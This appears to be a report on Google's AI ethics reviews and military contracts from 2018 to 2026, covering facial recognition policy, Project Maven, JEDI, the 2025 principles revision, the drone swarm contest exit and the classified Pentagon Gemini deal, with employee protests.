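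Google Photos groups pictures of the same person, and users can then label the group. In its White House submission, Google classed this kind of clustering among the applications that do not identify individuals. The grouping itself does not identify anyone, but once a user names a group, the user can find that person in other photographs, which is close to identification from that person's point of view.

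The Intercept (2024) reported that the Israeli military had used the facial recognition features in Google Photos on people in Gaza, and argued that this conflicted with Google's rule against using Photos for activities that cause "serious and immediate harm to people". If the report is right, an army got a working recognition tool from a consumer app while Google was declining to sell one to developers. An app is clumsier than an API, which a customer can connect to its own cameras and databases, but Photos users don't have to pass a review as film studios do to use Celebrity Recognition.

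Customers can also build recognition systems on Google's cloud. If they wanted Google's help with a custom system, the request would probably go to the committee that reviews custom AI deals. A customer who only rented servers and ran its own recognition software would not need that help, and Google's statements about APIs don't rule this out. Google made a similar distinction over Maven, when it accepted that the new contractor would use its basic cloud service. The Vision API could even help, since it finds each face and marks the eyes, nose and mouth. A developer could then crop the face and pass it to another company's recognition model. Google's acceptable use policies would still apply, but to enforce them Google would have to find out what the customer was doing.

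Newer AI models make the boundary less clear. Google sells API access to its Gemini models, which accept images. Such models can sometimes name a public figure in a photograph because they learned the face in training. This ability is much more limited than a tool that lets a police force search its own database, but Walker almost certainly did not have it in mind in 2018.

### The position in 2026

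Google Cloud still does not offer general-purpose facial recognition through its Vision API. As of August 2026, Google Cloud's *Detect faces* states that "Specific individual Facial Recognition is not supported", much as it did in 2015. This is good evidence of what the product does now, but it does not commit Google to keeping the restriction. Celebrity Recognition remains available only to media and entertainment companies and approved partners.

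Google does not appear to have announced that it has answered the questions Walker raised. Some of the policy questions were for governments to settle. In 2020, according to the ACLU, Pichai backed a proposed five-year European Union ban on face recognition in public places. On its policy page, which was still online in July 2026, Google writes that face recognition should not be used for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, though it dropped that exclusion from the AI Principles in 2025.

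The same page probably gives the best idea of what the unnamed questions were. Google asks product teams to consider intended use, consent, data handling, performance and the user interface. They must decide, for instance, how accurate a product should be before launch and how much its accuracy may vary between people. Google says universal requirements would be unreasonable, because a phone lock needs a higher standard than an app that matches selfies to portraits. By that reasoning, the questions may have no answer for a general-purpose API, whose uses Google cannot know in advance. The delay could last indefinitely if Google applies this reasoning consistently, though the company could still decide that contract terms and customer checks are enough.

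## How the post was read after Project Maven

The December post drew little press coverage, and the technology sites that reported it brought up Project Maven, which Walker had left out. VentureBeat summarised the reviews and training, then listed Google's past embarrassments, including a 2015 photo-labelling error that tagged a Black couple as gorillas, the Maven contract and the staff letter. 9to5Google described the AI Principles as a response to the Maven backlash and the post as an account of how Google would enforce them. Neither site asked what the reviewers had done about military deals.

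### Three readings of Google's conduct

On the most favourable reading, Google was keeping its promise to the staff who had protested, though it had promised less than their letter demanded. They had asked it to draft, publicise and enforce a policy. By December it had published the Principles, announced that the Maven contract would lapse and appointed reviewers. In October it had decided not to bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because of the Principles.

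A sceptic could reply that Google was judging its own work against standards loose enough to pass. Kelleher had called the Principles a "vague pledge" in June, and Walker himself described them as "intentionally high-level". Reviewers who decide both what a principle means and which one takes priority when two conflict can defend almost any outcome, so the number of reviews doesn't show that the reviews were strict. Data Center Dynamics gave a concrete reason for doubt in October 2018, when it wrote that Project Dragonfly, Google's planned search engine for China, would probably violate three of the four exclusions.

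Critics in defence circles thought Google was abandoning national security work, though they were reacting more to its exit from Maven than to Walker's post. Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* named Peter Thiel of Palantir, a Google rival, and the Republican politician Josh Hawley among those promoting this view. Their best argument is that the military can't safely depend on a supplier that may leave when its staff object. The stakes also seemed high to the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, which had compared the race to adopt AI to the race for nuclear weapons in the 1940s, according to The Intercept.

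Some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google in March 2026 because it had dropped a military contract in 2018, according to a New York Times report quoted in Alex Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). Turner was a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind that year.

### Walker's own account

Walker denied that Google was leaving defence. In the early 2019 email to staff about the end of Maven, he wrote that Google was still exploring military work in areas such as cybersecurity, search and rescue, training and health care. The Intercept thought he was hedging on Google's exit from Maven, because the project's new contractor would still use Google's servers. Walker did not say what Google would earn from this or which parts of Maven the servers would support.

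At a conference of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in November 2019, Walker called the public perception of Google "frustrating" and said the 2018 decision concerned "a discrete contract, not a broader statement about our willingness" to work with the Pentagon. He said Google had wanted to "press the reset button" while it developed principles and a review process. It was now working with the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center on cybersecurity, health care and business automation, and with the research agency DARPA on making AI more robust. It was also seeking the certifications needed to handle classified data. These contracts are good evidence against the charge of abandonment, though they did not guarantee that Google would never walk away again.

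Walker did rule out weapons, but for a different reason from the one in the Principles. "It's a nascent technology," he said, so Google wanted to be very careful and was not pursuing that area, "given our background". The Principles excluded weapons regardless of how mature the technology was, whereas Walker's reason would weaken as the technology improved.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told the same conference that Maven "was not a weapons project". He partly blamed the revolt on Google's decision not to tell its employees about the work. If Shanahan was right about Maven, Google could have renewed the contract without breaking its weapons exclusion, and it probably left more because of the protests than because of the rule it wrote afterwards.

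### Could reviewers refuse a deal?

The review process binds Google only if reviewers can refuse a deal that managers want and the standard they apply is fixed, or at least hard to change. A rule does little to restrain a company that can rewrite it when following it would cost too much money. Google has a better record of refusing deals than of keeping the standard fixed.

Google announced on 8 October 2018 that it would not bid for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a cloud contract that would serve every branch of the military for up to ten years. In Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, a spokesperson said of the contract that Google "couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles", and parts of it went beyond Google's government certifications. Google had provisional approval to handle government data at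 a "moderate" security level, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearance, according to Firstpost. Google also argued that the Pentagon should use several cloud suppliers instead of one. Edwards (2018) reported that Google executive Aileen Black said the company was "heavily pursuing" contracts that allowed this.

The missing certifications make it hard to tell how much Google gave up because of the Principles. If it had little chance of winning, it gave up little by staying out. But Google could have explained the decision by the certifications alone. It was also trying to win the Pentagon back as a customer, and Pichai had visited at the end of September to smooth relations, so it had some reason not to mention ethics. It cited the Principles anyway, so they probably did play a part. Google said nothing about its reviewers, however, so the episode is weaker evidence that the review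 process itself could stop a deal. It is odd that Walker left JEDI out of the December post, since it was his best example of Google turning away from a customer.

The drone swarm contest is stronger evidence. Early in 2026 Google submitted a proposal to a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge for technology that would let commanders direct autonomous drone swarms by voice. The proposal was among the successful entries, but on 11 February Google told the government it was dropping out. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson added that the company wanted to focus on "initiatives where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone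 Swarms*.

The review may not have caused Google to leave the contest, and a shortage of engineers could have mattered too. Still, Google left within weeks of advancing, which fits an ethics objection at least as well as a staffing problem. The weapons exclusion had been removed a year earlier, so reviewers could apparently still object to a project without a written ban to cite. Even Turner, who criticizes Google harshly elsewhere, concluded that it has an ethics review "with teeth that bite, at least sometimes". The public learned of the review only because Bloomberg saw the records.

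### Did the standard stay fixed?

Google removed the four exclusions on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, explained the new Principles in a Google post. They argued that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and bodies such as the G7 had since published common frameworks for it. They also described a global competition for AI leadership in "an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". They wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies that shared democratic values should work with governments to protect people and support national security.

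The revised Principles have three headings, which are bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Hassabis and Manyika wrote that Google would stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and would assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh potential risks". Google would also consider whether a customer needed custom research or only widely available technology.

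Much of this was already in the 2018 text. The exclusion on overall harm included a test of benefits against risks, and the question about custom work was one of Pichai's four factors. The reference to international law also remained, but as a general aim instead of a category of forbidden work. Google removed the specific rules on weapons and surveillance.

This helps to explain a dispute over whether Google's principles changed at all. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), Hassabis said, "Our values and our intent has not changed." He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons and trusted Google's committees to think through difficult trade-offs. He went further in Perrigo's interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025), saying "Nothing's changed about our principles" and that the fundamental requirement had always been that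 benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm. He is right that Google had always weighed benefits against risks, but in 2018 it had also promised not to build weapons, whatever the benefits, and it had since dropped that promise, even if its intentions were the same.

Three Democratic-caucus senators, Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch, objected that the February post did not mention the removal. In a letter to Pichai (Office of Senator Markey, 2025), they asked why Google had dropped the limits and whether it was developing weapons, surveillance technology that violated international norms, or other products likely to cause overall harm. They also asked whether Google would consult workers, experts and affected communities before any project that conflicted with the 2018 Principles. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team, predicted in The Boston Globe's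 *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* that Google would now probably work on technology "that can kill people". Google's entry into the drone contest gives her prediction some support, although Google later withdrew.

In a passage Turner quotes from *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind, Hassabis makes a serious argument against fixed rules. He says people who draw bright lines years in advance will "probably draw the lines in the wrong places". A rule from 2018 might, for instance, stop Google from helping a democracy defend itself in unforeseen circumstances. Turner replies that a principle is useful because people commit to it in advance and so cannot talk themselves out of it later.

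Hassabis and Turner disagree mainly about how a company's judgement changes over time. Hassabis expects Google to know more when a hard case arrives, while Turner expects it to be under more pressure. Both can happen at once, and deciding whether to take a large contract is a bad time to find out which effect is stronger.

Turner also proposed a way to let Google change its mind, but not quietly. In April 2026, Turner sent Hassabis a 25-page framework under which seven senior employees would advise on defence contracts. Google could overrule them, but would have to disclose each override in an annual report to its AI staff. It could also dissolve the group, but only with advance notice. By Turner's account, Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy staff, who never gave a verdict. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected the framework's contract terms, but the reporting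 rules would have applied inside Google and not needed the Pentagon's agreement.

### The classified agreement of April 2026

By 2026 Google was already supplying the Pentagon with Gemini for unclassified work. It extended this to classified work at 4 p.m. on 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The deal amended an existing contract and included API access to Google's models. Most of what is public about the terms comes from press reports:

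- The Pentagon may use the technology for "any lawful governmental purpose", according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*.
- The contract states that the technology "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that people do not properly supervise, as Nolan reported.
- Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions about operations.
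- Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters if the government asks.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Decoder that "should not be used for" has no legal weight, so the Pentagon would not breach the contract by ignoring it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center pointed out that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person to intervene between the choice of a target and the order to fire. Bullock thought OpenAI's agreement seemed stricter because it appeared to give some contractual guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance. He cautioned in an interview with Nolan that OpenAI had published less of its contract, and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

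The government defends such terms by arguing that a supplier has no right to dictate national policy. Elected officials, unlike Google's executives, answer to voters for how the military behaves. But this argument is less reassuring where the law has gaps. A contract that allows every lawful use would allow US authorities to use AI to analyse personal data bought from brokers. Legal experts told Nolan that this is lawful and could in practice amount to mass surveillance.

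The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* considered the agreement alongside the drone swarm exit and concluded that Google would sell general-purpose AI but not build specific weapons. Walker had relied on a similar distinction in 2019, when he told staff that Maven's new contractor would get basic computing and no AI. The distinction mattered more then, because someone still had to build the software that recognised objects in drone footage. Gemini can already interpret images and text, so a customer needs much less custom work to adapt it for military use, but a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that current models are too large and slow to run directly on something like a drone.

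The agreement also showed that reviewers have to know what they are judging, a condition that the argument about refusals and fixed standards leaves out. Turner asks how Google can weigh benefits against harms if it cannot find out what the Pentagon does with Gemini. On a classified network with no connection to the internet, Google would not see the requests or the answers. Google said in 2018 that it would not bid on JEDI partly because it could not be sure the contract would fit the Principles, but in 2026 it accepted a contract under which it may never be able to check.

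### The staff letter and Walker's memo

On the day Google signed, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to reject classified work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. The organisers said Google had proposed wording to prevent domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human control, while the Pentagon wanted to allow "all lawful uses". The employees thought even Google's wording was unenforceable, because Pentagon policy bars outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems. They concluded that Google could prevent such harms only by staying out of classified work for now.

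Walker, by then Alphabet's president of global affairs, answered in a memo the next day. "We have proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days," he wrote, according to the Financial Times. He argued that Google's staying engaged with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technology. He said Google had already done classified work on cybersecurity, veterans' health care and translation for diplomats, and that governments could already use open-source AI for national security. He agreed that AI was not appropriate for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and said Google's approach was in line with that of other major AI laboratories.

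Walker's point about open-source AI suggests that Google could not have kept AI out of the military by refusing. A refusal might still have made a difference, since the Pentagon presumably wanted Gemini because it was better or more convenient than the free alternatives. The comparison with other laboratories holds for OpenAI and xAI, which had accepted similar terms, but not for Anthropic, which had refused them. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and moved to cancel its contracts, so Google had reason to fear that it would lose more than one deal if it refused.

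Walker's memo also shows that his position had moved. In 2019 he said that Google was not pursuing weapons. In 2026 he objected to Google's AI in autonomous weapons only where human oversight was missing. The comparison is inexact, because the later statement concerns what Google's customers do rather than what Google builds. Google could sell Gemini to the Pentagon and still decline to design a weapon, as it apparently did with the drone swarms.

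### Resignations and reduced leverage

The letter later reached about a thousand signatures, a quarter of the Maven total, and Google kept the contract. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power and that Google had shut down the internal social network and many of the internal mailing lists that staff could use to organise. Some employees did not know about the deal. Google also had more to lose than in 2018, when Maven was a small contract and the Pentagon had not yet punished an AI company for refusing its terms. According to the Financial Times, opponents began to ask instead for more transparency and better oversight of military uses.

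Turner resigned over the agreement and published the essay about it in July. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August to start a company. Turner had hoped Dean would threaten to leave over the contract, but acknowledges that no public evidence connects Dean's departure to it. Fortune (2026) described the fight over defence contracts as one of several strains on DeepMind that summer, including delayed models and the loss of prominent researchers.

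Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids. Before she left, she said that management had mainly responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust company leaders to sign good contracts, "but it's all left very broad," The Next Web reported.
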